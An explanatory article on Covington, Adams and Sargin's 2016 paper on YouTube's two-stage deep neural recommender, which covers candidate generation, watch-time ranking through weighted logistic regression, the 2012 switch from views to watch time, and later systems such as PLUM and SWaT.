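# Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016)

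## The recommendation problem YouTube faced in 2016

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016), a research paper by Google software engineers Paul Covington, Jay Adams and Emre Sargin, describes how YouTube chose which videos to suggest to each viewer. YouTube used a recommender system, a program that predicts what a person will want from a catalogue too big to browse and shows them a short list. The team presented the paper at the Association for Computing Machinery's tenth conference on recommender systems, in Boston on 18 September 2016, according to Tubefilter's *Reverse Engineering The YouTube Algorithm* (2017).

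The paper describes two neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted during training, called parameters, rather than from hand-written rules. The first network does candidate generation, retrieving a few hundred videos that may suit the viewer from a pool of millions. The second does ranking. It scores the retrieved videos, and the viewer sees the highest scorers in order. The models have about one billion parameters, and Google trained them on hundreds of billions of examples.

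Thousands of later papers cite this one, and a 2026 list of milestones in recommender research includes it. The Morning Paper's blog summary, *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations*, called it "a changing of the guard" in the month of the conference. At the time, few researchers had used deep networks, which have several layers of computation, to make recommendations.

### One viewer's home page

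Suppose a viewer called Ruth opens the YouTube app on her phone. This week she has watched highlights of two tennis matches and a video on making fresh pasta, and she has searched for "knife skills". Her screen has room for a few thumbnails. Each time the app shows her a thumbnail, it counts as an impression, whether or not she taps it. The click-through rate is the share of impressions that viewers click.

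Covington and colleagues name three things that make it hard to fill those places well: scale, freshness and noise.

YouTube had more than a billion users and millions of videos, and many methods that work on small problems failed at that size. For comparison, *Recommender systems in industrial contexts* (Meyer, 2012), a thesis on the recommender of the French telecoms company Orange, reported results for a catalogue of around 20,000 items. YouTube also had only tens of milliseconds for scoring while a user waited for a page to load, far too little for a careful calculation on every video in the catalogue.

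Freshness is a problem because people upload many hours of video every second. The engineers consistently saw that viewers prefer new videos, though not at the expense of relevance, but a video uploaded this morning has almost no viewing record to learn from. The page should also respond to changes in Ruth's own record, such as the pasta video she has just finished. The system has to balance exploration, showing her something new partly to find out who likes it, with exploitation, showing her an established video it already predicts she will watch. Training makes the freshness problem worse because a model fitted to several weeks of past behaviour favours videos that were popular in those weeks, and the candidate generation network needs a specific correction for this.

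The evidence of what viewers like is noisy. Viewers rarely tell YouTube what they thought of a video. They can press the thumbs-up button or answer a survey, but for most obscure videos almost nobody does. The engineers therefore trained on implicit feedback, which is behaviour, such as clicks and viewing time, that suggests what people like. In candidate generation, a completed video counted as a positive example. Implicit feedback is far more plentiful than explicit feedback, but it is ambiguous. Someone who leaves a tennis video after forty seconds may have been bored or may have been interrupted. Titles and descriptions don't help much either, because the information attached to videos follows no consistent scheme.

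The system has two stages mainly because of scale. The first stage has to cover millions of videos, so each comparison must be fast. The second stage can use more computation per video because it compares only the few hundred that the first stage selects. The first stage uses embeddings, which are learned lists of numbers that represent videos, search terms or users, so that related items lie close together. Two tennis videos end up near each other because similar people watch them, even if nobody has labelled either as tennis. The network also computes a list for Ruth from her history, and the videos nearest to it become her candidates.

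Embeddings also account for most of the model's parameters. In the paper's experiments, each embedding was a list of 256 numbers, so one million videos took 256 million parameters. The network had a second set of the same size for search terms and a third for the videos it might predict, for a total of 768 million.

The other two difficulties are reasons to evaluate the remaining few hundred videos carefully. The ranking network can use hundreds of facts about each one, including how Ruth responded to similar videos before, to help it interpret an ambiguous click. Splitting the work also lets the system rank candidates from several sources together, and one of those sources could, in principle, specialise in new uploads.

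### How the engineers judged a change

Engineers can test a new model on existing records before showing its recommendations to viewers. For example, if the logs show that Ruth watched a knife-skills video on Friday, the engineers can train the model on what she did before Friday, then check whether that video is among its predictions. The behaviour kept out of training is called holdout data. This test is quick and doesn't expose viewers to bad recommendations. However, Ruth could only watch videos she came across, so if the new model suggests a good video that she never saw, the suggestion counts as a miss.

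An A/B test avoids this by changing the real page. Randomly chosen users get the new system while the rest keep the old one, and the engineers compare what the two groups do. In one such test, YouTube removed a thin border around its thumbnails, found nearly 2% more clicks on suggested videos, and made the change for everyone.

Covington and colleagues used holdout data to guide development but based the final decision on A/B tests, because the two sets of results did not always match. Meyer had found a related problem at Orange, where the usual error score for predicted ratings showed no clear correlation with his other measures of a good recommendation, so a better score did not necessarily mean a better recommender.

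The engineers put great weight on live tests, so it matters that they did not publish the size of their live gains. The abstract refers to "dramatic performance improvements", and the paper reports results on holdout data, but it describes the A/B results only in words. For instance, it reports that drawing the same number of training examples from every user improved the live measurements, but not by how much. Google also did not release the recommender's code or the viewing data, although TensorFlow, the software library the recommender was built on, was open source. Outsiders could therefore try the design on their own data but could not check its effect on YouTube.

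### From views to watch time

An A/B test also needs a quantity to compare, and YouTube had changed its main one four years earlier.

When Cristos Goodrow took charge of search and recommendations in early 2011, the team put video views above everything else. He recalled in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015) that the engineers set machine learning to maximise clicks, and views shot up. Then they noticed that people were hopping from video to video instead of finishing long ones. In a later post for YouTube, Goodrow gave the example of someone looking for highlights of a 2011 Wimbledon match. The thumbnail and title suggest match footage, but the video shows a person in a bedroom talking about the match. The viewer tries another video and finds another fan talking. Each video counted as a view, so a long, annoying search added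 more views than one that found the footage at once.

Some uploaders made money from this. In early 2012 YouTube displayed video responses prominently among the suggestions for popular videos. A group of women who became known as "reply girls" posted short, often irrelevant responses with thumbnails that showed their cleavage. Many viewers clicked and then left, and many pressed "dislike", which the system also counted as engagement. The press estimated that one of the women, Alejandra Gaitan, earned around a hundred dollars a clip.

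YouTube announced a remedy on 12 March 2012 in a post titled *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos*. Recommendations would still take clicks into account, but would give more weight to time watched. The post compared the old method to suggesting a television programme because many people had flipped past it. Gaitan feared that the change would "kill almost every reply channel".

Views fell by about 20% in a day. Goodrow told Business Insider that just as many people kept visiting and watch time rose significantly. According to the same article, average watch time had reached four minutes by May, up from one minute a year earlier, though other changes during that year may have contributed. Later in 2012 YouTube extended the policy to its search results and summed up the experiments as "less clicking, more watching".

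That August, Eric Meyerson, who handled YouTube's communications with video makers, explained the reasoning in a YouTube post, "Why We Focus on Watch Time". Adweek's *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views* noted his explanation at the time of the search change. He wrote that the old design had rewarded videos for attracting clicks rather than for keeping viewers engaged. YouTube would now favour videos that lengthened the whole visit, including whatever the viewer watched next. Shortening a video to raise the share of it that people watched would therefore not help its maker, and padding it might lose the audience.

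Meyerson argued that people who watch more are happier with what they have found. He added that longer viewing opened up more revenue for YouTube's partners. It also gave YouTube more chances to show advertisements, so the company had a commercial reason to like this measure whether or not he was right about happiness. Watch time is a proxy for satisfaction, meaning a measurable quantity that is optimised in its place. It works well against the bedroom videos, since a viewer who has been tricked soon leaves. It is a poorer guide when someone stays and regrets it. Goodrow later conceded that "not all watchtime is equal", citing the late nights he had spent on random videos.

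The 2016 ranking network kept watch time as the proxy but applied it to each impression, whereas Meyerson had described a goal for the whole visit. The network predicts expected watch time, which is the average time watched per impression, counting unclicked impressions as zero.

### The systems before the neural networks

The methods for finding videos had also changed. In 2008, according to Goodrow, YouTube ranked videos by popularity and showed everyone much the same list. Ruth would have seen the day's biggest sports and music videos regardless of what she had watched before. Few people watched the videos on the list.

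Davidson, Liebald and colleagues (2010), in *The YouTube video recommendation system*, described a personal version built on videos that people watched together. For each pair of videos *i* and *j*, the system counted the viewing sessions that included both, then corrected for how popular each one was. In its simplest form the score is

r(i, j) = c(i, j) / (c(i) × c(j))

where c(i, j) is the number of sessions with both videos, and c(i) and c(j) are the total views of each. Take a tennis highlight that Ruth has watched. Suppose 100 sessions pair it with a player interview that has 500 views, and 400 sessions pair it with a pop song that has a million. The song has more viewers in common with the highlight, but the interview scores 500 times higher, because a fifth of its views come alongside the highlight. The system started from videos Ruth had watched or liked, gathered the ones related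 to them, and then gathered the ones related to those.

Recommendations produced about 60% of the video clicks on the home page, and their click-through rate was 207% of that for the "Most Viewed" list. These effects are large, but they are measured in clicks, which YouTube gave less weight two years later.

*Content-based Related Video Recommendations*, a Google demonstration, explains that counting videos watched together works very well for fairly popular videos, because many people must watch two videos in sequence before the system can connect them. A new video has no such viewing history, and an old video with a tiny audience may never get enough.

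By 2016 YouTube had moved to matrix factorisation, which together with the nearest-neighbour family that includes co-watch counting made up the two major approaches in Meyer's thesis. Picture a table with a row for every user and a column for every video, almost all of it blank because nobody watches more than a sliver of the catalogue. Matrix factorisation gives each user a short list of numbers, *u*, and each video another, *v*. It predicts how well they match by multiplying the lists position by position and adding up the results:

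score = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ

If each list had only two numbers, Ruth's might be (0.9, 0.6). A tennis video at (0.8, 0.1) then scores 0.72 + 0.06 = 0.78 for her, a cookery video at (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.63, and a motor-racing video at (0.1, 0.1) scores 0.15. Training adjusts all the numbers until the scores fit what people watched, without anyone deciding that the first number means tennis. YouTube's version used a rank loss, a penalty for putting videos in the wrong order. These lists, called embeddings, can connect Ruth to a video that no one has watched alongside any of hers, as long as the wider pattern of viewing places it near her.

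The first neural networks that Covington and colleagues tried largely imitated this method, using only the videos a user had already watched. The engineers describe the finished design as a non-linear generalisation of factorisation. The system still compares a list of numbers for the user with one for each video, but several layers of computation now produce the user's list. Those layers can also take in Ruth's search for knife skills, her country and the fact that she is on a phone, which plain factorisation cannot easily use.

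## Finding a few hundred candidate videos

The candidate generation network turns Ruth's record into a single embedding, the user vector *u*, which YouTube uses to find her few hundred candidates.

### From a viewing history to a user vector

The network receives Ruth's record as identifiers, one for each recent video and one for each word or pair of words in her recent searches, and looks up an embedding for each. Ruth has watched three videos this week and another viewer may have watched forty, but the next layers need an input of fixed length, so the network averages the embeddings. If her tennis videos had the two-number embeddings (0.8, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3), and the pasta video had (0.0, 0.8), her average would be (0.5, 0.4). Covington and colleagues also tried adding the embeddings together and taking the largest value in each position, but averaging worked best.

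The network joins two averages, one for videos and one for searches, to embeddings of Ruth's region and device. It also takes, as plain numbers, her age, her gender and whether she has signed in. These facts matter most for a new viewer, who has no history to average.

These inputs pass through several layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and replaces any negative result with zero. This replacement lets the effect of one input depend on another, so a search for "football" can move the user vector towards one sport in Brazil and another in the United States. Without it, each output would be a single weighted sum of the original inputs, and Ruth's country would shift the result by the same amount whatever she had searched for. The 256 outputs of the last layer are the user vector, *u*.

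### Scoring a million videos

The engineers treated recommendation as a classification problem with one class for every video. The network holds an embedding *v* for each video it can predict, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

P(video i) = exp(v_i·u) / Σ_j exp(v_j·u)

Here v_i·u is the same score as in matrix factorisation, exp(x) is the constant e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, and Σ_j adds up the results for every video. Suppose the catalogue held only the tennis, cookery and motor-racing videos that scored 0.78, 0.63 and 0.15 for Ruth. The exponentials are 2.18, 1.88 and 1.16, which add up to 5.22. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 42%, 36% and 22%.

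If Ruth watched the cookery video next, training raises its probability from 36% and lowers the other two. It does this by adjusting the three video embeddings and everything that produced *u*, including the layers' weights and the embeddings of the videos and search words in her history.

The probability concerns only which video Ruth watches next. A completed four-minute clip and a completed two-hour lecture each count as one positive example, so the system doesn't use watch time until the ranking stage.

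With a million videos, computing the sum in the denominator takes a million exponentials for every training example. The engineers therefore compared the watched video with a random sample of several thousand others, called negatives, which made training more than 100 times faster. Training still needs some negatives because they push unrelated groups of videos apart. *Softmax training*, a page from Google's machine-learning course, gives the example of YouTube viewers who mostly watch videos in one language. A model trained only on watched videos can arrange the videos well within each language, yet place two languages in the same region by chance, which the course calls folding. It may then recommend videos in a language the viewer doesn't speak.

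Sampling distorts the total because some videos are sampled as negatives more often than others. Importance weighting corrects this by dividing each sampled video's exponential by its chance of selection, so a video with a 1-in-100 chance counts 100 times. On average, the sample then gives the same total as the full catalogue.

When Ruth opens the app, YouTube can skip calculating the probabilities. The sum is the same for every video, so the videos with the highest v_i·u are also the most probable. Sijun (2020), in *System Overview*, a set of reading notes on the paper, calls this shortcut "a really smart decision". The remaining task is a nearest-neighbour search, which existing software can do approximately by examining only the promising parts of the catalogue. An approximate search may miss a few good matches, but the choice of search method made little difference to A/B results.

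### Choosing the training examples

The network is trained to predict which video a user will watch next, as a proxy for recommending good videos. It can get better at this prediction without making better recommendations, and much of the engineers' work went into preventing that.

Many earlier systems hid a random video from someone's history and predicted it from the rest. Suppose Ruth watches three episodes of a cookery series in order. If the engineers hide episode two, the network can infer it from episode three, but when her real home page needs to recommend episode two, she hasn't watched episode three yet. People also tend to start with a musical genre's best-known artists before moving on to obscure ones, so the order of viewing carries information. Covington and colleagues instead picked a watch and had the network predict it using only what the viewer had done before it. This approach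 did better in A/B tests.

If someone has just searched for "taylor swift", the next video they watch is very likely to come from the results page. A network with this information can predict the next watch well by reproducing that page, but the results page makes a very poor home page. The engineers therefore discarded the order of searches and kept an unordered collection of words, so the network no longer had information about which search came immediately before the watch.

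Covington and colleagues also took the same number of training examples from every user, so that a small, very active group would not dominate the results. Otherwise, someone who watches 200 videos a week would have as much influence as twenty people who watch ten each. The examples came from all viewing on YouTube, including videos embedded in other websites, rather than only from clicks on recommendations. A system trained only on its own suggestions would rarely learn about videos that people found in other ways.

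The remaining correction is for freshness. Suppose the training data covers 28 days with the same amount of viewing each day, and a new clip attracts 1% of all watches on each of the last two. Its average share over the whole period is only about 0.07%. A network without information about time will tend towards that average and badly underestimate the clip's current share.

The engineers added a feature called example age, the time between a watch and the end of the training data. It can be very different from the age of the video. During training, the network can associate a video with recent watches. When making recommendations, YouTube sets example age to zero or slightly below so that the network predicts for the present. In the paper's test, predictions without the feature stayed fairly flat as a video aged, while predictions with it closely followed the actual burst of viewing shortly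 after upload.

### What the layers and features added

Covington and colleagues tested how much depth mattered by comparing networks with zero to four hidden layers. Each network received up to 50 recent watches and 50 recent searches per person, drawn from a million videos and a million search terms. The deepest network had layers of 2,048, 1,024, 512 and 256 units, in that order.

The version with no hidden layers performed about as well as the old matrix-factorisation system, as one would expect, since it was also effectively a linear factorisation. Adding layers improved the score on holdout data, and so did adding searches, example age and other features to the watch history. The features helped more when there were layers to combine them. The engineers stopped at four layers because the extra benefit was shrinking and training had become difficult.

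This supports the claim that depth helps predict the next watch when the network has enough information to combine. It is weaker evidence that depth improves recommendations, because the engineers had already found that holdout scores did not always match A/B test results.

### Later changes to embeddings and rewards

In the 2016 design, each video's embedding was a row in a table, and a video uploaded after training had no row. Xinyang Yi and other Google researchers described a two-tower model in *Sampling-Bias-Corrected Neural Modeling for Large Corpus Item Recommendations* (2019). One network computes the user's embedding, and another computes the video's embedding from its features, so a new upload can get an embedding before anyone has watched it. The model still uses nearest-neighbour search to match users with videos.

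Yi and colleagues took their negative examples from videos watched by other people in the same training batch. This takes little computation, but popular videos appear as negatives so often that training pushes their scores too low. The system estimated how often each video appeared and corrected for it. In a live YouTube test, engagement rose by 0.37% with the correction and 0.20% without it.

In the same year Minmin Chen, Covington and four colleagues described a YouTube candidate generator that used REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning method. It raised the probability of recommendations that had led to a high reward, rather than only imitating past watches. The logs contained only what earlier versions of YouTube had recommended, so the researchers weighted the examples to correct for this. If an old version recommended a video 1% of the time and the new model would recommend it 5% of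 the time, the basic correction counted that example five times. The researchers also adjusted the method for pages that show several videos at once, where raising the probability of a video that is already likely to appear makes little difference.

### PLUM and Semantic IDs

*PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger break with the 2016 design. PLUM adapts Gemini, Google's large language model, to generate the identifiers of videos a person may want to watch. YouTube uses it to find both long videos and Shorts, its short-form videos. Cristos Goodrow, who led the switch to watch time in 2012, is a co-author of the paper.

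A language model works with a vocabulary of small units called tokens, and giving each of billions of videos its own token would be impractical. PLUM gives each video a Semantic ID, a short sequence of codes based on its content. A network combines embeddings of the video's content, such as its images, sound and text, and then chooses codes for the result one at a time. Suppose the combined embedding of a knife-skills video is (0.84, 0.31). The nearest entry in the first list of codes might be code 17, at (0.80, 0.20), which leaves a remainder of (0.04, 0.11). The nearest entry to that remainder in the second list might be code 5, at (0.05, 0.10). The ID then begins 17, 5, and later codes describe smaller remainders. The first list has 2,048 codes, and each later list has half as many as the one before.

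Videos with similar content tend to share their first codes. Training also gives similar IDs to videos that people often watch together, so it still uses the co-watching signal from 2010. In a simplified test, the right video was among the model's top ten predictions 14.4% of the time when training used this signal and 12.6% when it didn't.

Google then trained Gemini further on equal parts viewing histories and information about videos, such as titles and transcripts. Finally, it trained the model to produce the Semantic ID of a video the viewer had clicked, drawing more examples from clicks with high reward scores. The 2016 network had treated all completed watches the same.

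To find candidates for Ruth, PLUM takes as input her recent history in order, along with other facts about her and the current video. It generates IDs one code at a time, keeping several of the most probable partial sequences at each step, some of which may lead to tennis videos and others to cookery. More than 95% of the IDs it generates match a real video. This process replaces the nearest-neighbour search, and the match between a person and a video no longer has to be reduced to v·u.

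He and colleagues compared PLUM's recommendations with those of YouTube's best existing candidate generator, a model they trace back to the REINFORCE work. The older model already used a transformer, the type of network behind language models, but kept most of its parameters in embedding tables. Each figure below is PLUM's result divided by the older model's.

| Measure | Long videos | Shorts |
|---|---:|---:|
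| Click-through rate | 1.42 | 1.33 |
| Watch time per view | 0.72 | 1.13 |
| Fraction of the video watched per view | 1.32 | 1.03 |
| Number of different videos making up 95% of impressions | 2.60 | 13.24 |

PLUM spread its recommendations over many more videos, especially among Shorts. For long videos, people clicked 42% more often and watched a larger fraction of each video, but spent 28% less time on each view, most likely because PLUM recommended shorter videos. If each click counts as one view, watch time per impression, the measure that the 2016 ranking network predicted, rose by only about 2% (1.42 × 0.72 = 1.02). The same calculation for Shorts gives a gain of about 50%.

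These ratios compare the recommendations from each model, and the effect on the whole service was much smaller. In a live experiment, YouTube added PLUM's candidates to the existing pool and gave the comparison group the same number of extra candidates from the older model. PLUM increased views of long videos by 0.80% and the satisfaction measure by 0.06%. For Shorts, both rose by 0.39%. He and colleagues do not report the change in total watch time, so we can't tell whether the shorter views of long videos reduced it.

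Most of the improvement came from the additional YouTube training rather than from Gemini's knowledge of language. On a test of whether the right video appeared in the top ten, a model without this training scored 0.19 when it started from random numbers and 0.23 when it started from Gemini. With the training, the scores were 0.27 and 0.28. According to AI Engineer (2025), a conference series that hosted a talk on the project, YouTube uses a shared Gemini-based recommender as the starting point for smaller models that do particular jobs.

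Training PLUM also took less than 55% of the computation its predecessor needed. Each example took more computation, but PLUM needed about 250 million examples a day instead of several billion.

### Whether recommendation still needs two stages

YouTube originally separated finding candidates from ranking them to save computation. Newer models can process a person's history once and use the result for both steps, so the split is less obviously necessary.

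*UniPinRec* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pinterest model that finds images by nearest-neighbour search and then reuses its calculations to rank them, though a separate ranking model still makes the final choice. Much like YouTube's 2016 model, it trains on sampled negatives and corrects for their frequency. It increased saves by 0.95% on pages that suggest images for a user's collection.

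Yandex Music replaced more than 15 candidate generators and two ranking stages with one model, *Gryphon-v2* (Lipkina, Tikhonovich and colleagues, 2026). The old system gathered about 10,000 tracks per request and narrowed them to 3,000 before the final ranking. Gryphon-v2 generates 1,024 Semantic IDs, converts them to at most 1,200 tracks, and ranks those. In an A/B test with 8% of eligible users in each group, total listening time rose by 1.62% and the number of people listening for at least seven minutes a day rose by 1.41%, while response time stayed about the same.

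This is strong evidence that a service doesn't need separate models, at least for music and over a short period. Lipkina and colleagues did not measure whether the new system narrowed the range of artists people heard. Gryphon-v2 still finds candidates and then ranks them, using different parts of the same network. When the researchers used the generator's own order instead of the ranking part's, the model was worse at placing tracks people liked above those they didn't. The ranking part had learned from a larger model that needed too much computation to run for every listener.

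At Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, the OneRec model also worked best as a candidate generator. It generates 512 candidates, and the app can show either OneRec's own top-ranked candidates or those chosen by a separate reward model. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites live results from Kuaishou in which showing OneRec's top-ranked candidates increased time in the app by 0.01% over the old multi-stage system, while using the reward model increased it by 0.54%.

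Chen and colleagues also found that training can improve the ranking of the top results while making a model worse at finding candidates. They took models that generate Semantic IDs and applied reinforcement learning, which rewards the item a person chose next and penalises the model's other suggestions, including many reasonable ones that people with similar histories did choose. On Amazon data for office products, the score for the first ten results rose from 11.6% to 12.6%, but the chance of finding the right item anywhere in the top 500 fell from 52.8% to 47.7%. Adding a training term that preserved the original order of items outside the model's suggestions recovered most of the loss and kept the gain at the top. The conflict therefore does not rule out using a single model for both jobs, but someone who checks only the first ten results will miss it.

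When He and colleagues described PLUM, YouTube still selected candidates separately before sending them through pre-ranking and ranking, and its catalogue had grown from millions of videos to billions. The researchers named ranking as a possible future use of PLUM.

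## Ranking the candidates by expected watch time

The second network takes the few hundred candidates and estimates how long Ruth would watch each one if the app showed it to her. The first network's scores aren't enough for this because they predict what she might watch next anywhere on YouTube, and she may like a video in general yet skip it on her home page because of a dull thumbnail. Candidates also come from several sources, whose scores aren't on a common scale.

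### The inputs

Covington and colleagues typically gave the ranking network hundreds of features. About half were categories, such as the video's identifier or the user's last search, and the network looked up an embedding for each. The rest were numbers. The team still put considerable effort into designing features by hand, which deep learning was supposed to spare them. The hard part was summarising a user's long series of past actions in a form relevant to the particular video being ranked.

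The most useful features described the viewer's past interactions with the candidate video and similar ones, such as how many videos the viewer had watched from the same channel and how long ago they had last watched one on the same topic. These features work across very different videos because nine earlier watches mean much the same for a tennis channel as for a cookery channel. The network also received the name of the source that suggested the candidate and the score that source gave it.

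Other features counted how often YouTube had already shown the viewer a video. If the app showed Ruth a pasta video this morning and she didn't watch it, the network will tend to score it lower the next time she opens the page, so she doesn't keep seeing the same list. But she may not have noticed it. In September 2026, PPC Land, a marketing news site, summarised an interview with Todd Beaupré, YouTube's senior director of growth and discovery. His team had looked into why a viewer seemed to be missing a channel's recent uploads, and found in the logs that YouTube had recommended them 19 times. The team also tested a limit of eight recommendations per video, but people sometimes click on a video after seeing it recommended more often than that.

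Neural networks train badly when their numerical inputs have very different ranges. The engineers therefore replaced each number with its quantile, the share of training values below it. If Ruth last watched a channel three days ago, and 30% of such gaps in the training data are shorter, the feature becomes 0.3. The network also received the square and the square root of this value, here 0.09 and 0.55, which helped it fit curved relationships.

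### Weighted logistic regression

When a model is fit directly to the number of seconds watched, extreme values dominate the usual squared-error penalty, because most impressions lead to no viewing and a few lead to hours of it.

The engineers instead adapted logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome such as a click. It estimates the odds of a click, which are the number of clicks divided by the number of impressions without one. If viewers click 20 of 1,000 impressions, the odds are 20/980, or about 0.02.

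In the weighted version, an unclicked impression still counts once, but a clicked one counts as many times as the number of seconds the viewer watched. For N impressions and k clicks, with watch times T_i, the odds become

odds = ΣT_i / (N − k)

Expected watch time, E[T], is the same total divided by all N impressions. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by N, and writing P for the click-through rate k/N, gives

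odds = E[T] / (1 − P) ≈ E[T] × (1 + P)

When the click probability P is small, the odds are close to the expected watch time E[T]. Suppose viewers click on 20 of 1,000 impressions and watch for 300 seconds after each click, a total of 6,000 seconds. The odds are 6,000/980 = 6.12, while the true expected watch time is 6,000/1,000 = 6.0 seconds per impression, so the prediction is 2% too high. In practice, the network estimates the odds separately for each impression from its features. The last layer outputs the logarithm of the odds, here 1.81, and YouTube takes the exponential to get a prediction in seconds.

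### The 2016 test results

The engineers compared versions of the network using pairs of impressions from the same page in the holdout data, one clicked and one not. If the network scored the unclicked video higher, they counted the clicked video's watch time as mispredicted. The loss is the mispredicted share of the clicked videos' total watch time. For example, if one clicked video was watched for 400 seconds and outscored its partner, and another was watched for 100 seconds but scored lower than its partner, the loss is 100 out of 500 seconds, or 20%.

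With no hidden layers, the loss was 41.6%. One layer of 1,024 units reduced it to 35.8%, a second layer of 512 to 34.7%, and a third of 256 to 34.6%. The first layer produced most of the improvement. The engineers chose the three-layer version, which had the lowest loss and still fit their limit on computing time.

Covington, Adams and Sargin also trained the three-layer network with equal weights for clicked and unclicked impressions, so that it predicted only clicks. The loss rose by 4.1% from 34.6%, to about 36.0% if the change is relative or 38.7% if it is in percentage points. The comparison favours the weighted method, because the test penalises mistakes in proportion to watch time and only the weighted network was trained on watch time. The result confirms that weighting lowers this loss on past data, but it can't show that watch time was the right thing to predict.

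### When clicks are common

The model's learned odds approximate expected watch time, but the approximation is inaccurate when the click probability P is large. If half of viewers click video A and watch for 100 seconds, while a tenth click video B and watch for 600, B has the higher expected watch time, at 60 seconds against 50. The learned odds are total watch time divided by the number of impressions without a click, which gives 100 for A and about 67 for B, so the model would rank A first.

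| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Click-through rate | 50% | 10% |
| Seconds watched per click | 100 | 600 |
| True expected watch time (seconds) | 50 | 60 |
| Learned odds | 100 | 66.7 |

The network would rank A first, although B brings more watch time. The error inflates the scores of videos with high click-through rates, which undermines the purpose of ranking by watch time, to resist clickbait.

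On YouTube's home page the error was probably small. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (Zhan, Pei and colleagues, 2022) puts the click-through rate in YouTube's system at around 1%. Even a channel's own subscribers probably click no more than about 10% of the time, according to Beaupré, and at 10% the odds overstate expected watch time by 11%. An error of that size could still reverse the order of two videos with similar expected watch times.

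Videos in feeds such as YouTube Shorts and TikTok start automatically. If every impression counts as a watch, N − k is zero and the odds have no finite value.

*SWaT* (Yang, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers at Meta and two universities, derives a version that avoids the problem. Suppose a viewer decides after each second whether to watch another, with the same chance of continuing each time. A 300-second watch is then 300 decisions to continue and one to stop. The 2016 method counts the 300 but leaves out the stop. Including it adds one to the denominator for every click, so the odds become ΣT_i/N, which is exactly the expected watch time. Videos A and B then get their true values of 50 and 60.

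However, the rate at which people stop watching changes during a video. Many leave in the first few seconds, and those who stay may watch to the end. SWaT's main models therefore divide the timeline into buckets. Suppose three buckets last 5, 7 and 10 seconds, and the model predicts that a viewer will watch 90% of the first, 60% of the second and 30% of the third. The expected watch time is 4.5 + 4.2 + 3.0 = 11.7 seconds. In this version, each bucket's training target is a share between 0 and 1, so one very long watch can't dominate training as it can when watches are weighted by their length in seconds.

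Yang and colleagues used public data from Kuaishou to test how often each method correctly predicted which of two watches was longer. The 2016 method was right 52.5% of the time, barely better than chance, and the bucket model 60.9%. *CREAD* (Sun, Ding and colleagues, 2024), a rival method, scored 60.1% and had a smaller average error in its predicted times. On a second dataset, which recorded time spent on search results, the 2016 method was only slightly behind. In a five-day live test on a short-video platform, SWaT increased watch time on long videos by about 5% compared with a production model other than the 2016 method. Total viewing may have changed much less, since the gain covers only long videos.

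### Other ways to predict watch time

Tubi, a free streaming service that shows advertisements, tested a replacement for weighted logistic regression where clicks still exist. Zheng, Chen and Niu (2025), in *Tweedie Regression for Video Recommendation System*, used a loss function based on the Tweedie distribution, which combines a spike at zero with a spread of positive values. Insurers use it because most policyholders claim nothing in a given year and the rest claim very different amounts. Impressions have a similar pattern. With the setting Tubi chose, the loss for a watch time x and a prediction m is

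loss = 2x/√m + 2√m

The first term penalises predictions that are too low, and the second penalises those that are too high. The average loss over many impressions is smallest when m equals the mean watch time, including zeros, so the method doesn't depend on clicks being rare.

In a simulation with 10,000 users, this loss produced 21% more viewing than the weighted method. The gain was far smaller in a one-week live test, where average viewing time rose by 0.15% and revenue by 0.4% compared with Tubi's best existing system, which used watch-time weights. The share of users who watched for more than five minutes during the week fell by 0.17%, so the extra viewing came from a slightly smaller group of people. Zheng and colleagues considered this drop acceptable given their business goal, but it might not be acceptable to someone who wanted to help as many viewers as possible find something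 to watch.

Even an accurate prediction of watch time can be a poor guide to interest, because longer videos leave more room for watch time. Suppose Ruth watches all of a one-minute pasta clip, then gives up on a twenty-minute pasta lecture after ninety seconds. The lecture has the higher watch time, though she probably liked the clip more. Researchers call this duration bias. The method from Zhan and colleagues groups videos by length and learns how each watch time ranks within its group, so the clip ranks high and the lecture low. It then converts the prediction back into seconds, so the final list can still favour long videos. *DADF* (2026) lists other approaches, including one that estimates how long a person would have kept watching if the video had not ended.

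Duration bias needs correcting if the service uses watch time as a proxy for what Ruth likes, because the lecture's score is then misleading. A service that only wants time to show advertisements can use the score as it is, since the lecture did supply thirty more seconds of watch time.

A single expected value also doesn't show differences in how people watch. An average of thirty seconds on a one-minute video could mean that everyone leaves halfway, or that half the viewers leave at once and the rest finish. In *Beyond a Scalar*, Liu (2026) proposes passing later parts of a recommender a short summary of the whole distribution of watch times, including the chances that someone finishes or replays the video. Liu writes that watch time is still the main sign of engagement in short-video feeds.

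### From watch time to satisfaction

In 2016, the order of videos on a user's page did not have to follow expected watch time exactly. Covington and colleagues describe the final score as generally a simple function of expected watch time, and they kept adjusting that function in response to A/B tests. They did not publish it.

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (2019), by other Google researchers, describes a system for ranking the list that YouTube shows beside a playing video. Its network makes several predictions instead of one, predicting engagement, such as clicks and time spent, separately from satisfaction, such as likes, ratings and dismissals. The system then multiplies the predictions, using weights that engineers tuned by hand.

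Those weights can determine the order. Suppose one video has a predicted watch time of 200 seconds and a predicted rating of 3 stars, and another has 150 seconds and 4.5 stars. Multiplying the two numbers gives 600 and 675, so the second video ranks first. If the system gives the rating less weight by taking its square root before multiplying, the results are about 346 and 318, and the first video ranks first. Logged behaviour alone can't show which order is right, because someone must first decide how much a star is worth in seconds.

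Training one network to predict several things can make some of the predictions worse, because the internal calculations that work best for predicting clicks may not suit ratings. The researchers divided part of the network into smaller networks called experts, and each prediction used its own mixture of them. In live tests against a smaller baseline network, a version with eight experts raised the time people spent watching recommendations by 0.45% and their survey ratings by 3.07%. An ordinary network that used the same amount of computation as the eight-expert version raised them by 0.1% and 1.89%, so more than half of the improvement in ratings came from the extra computation.

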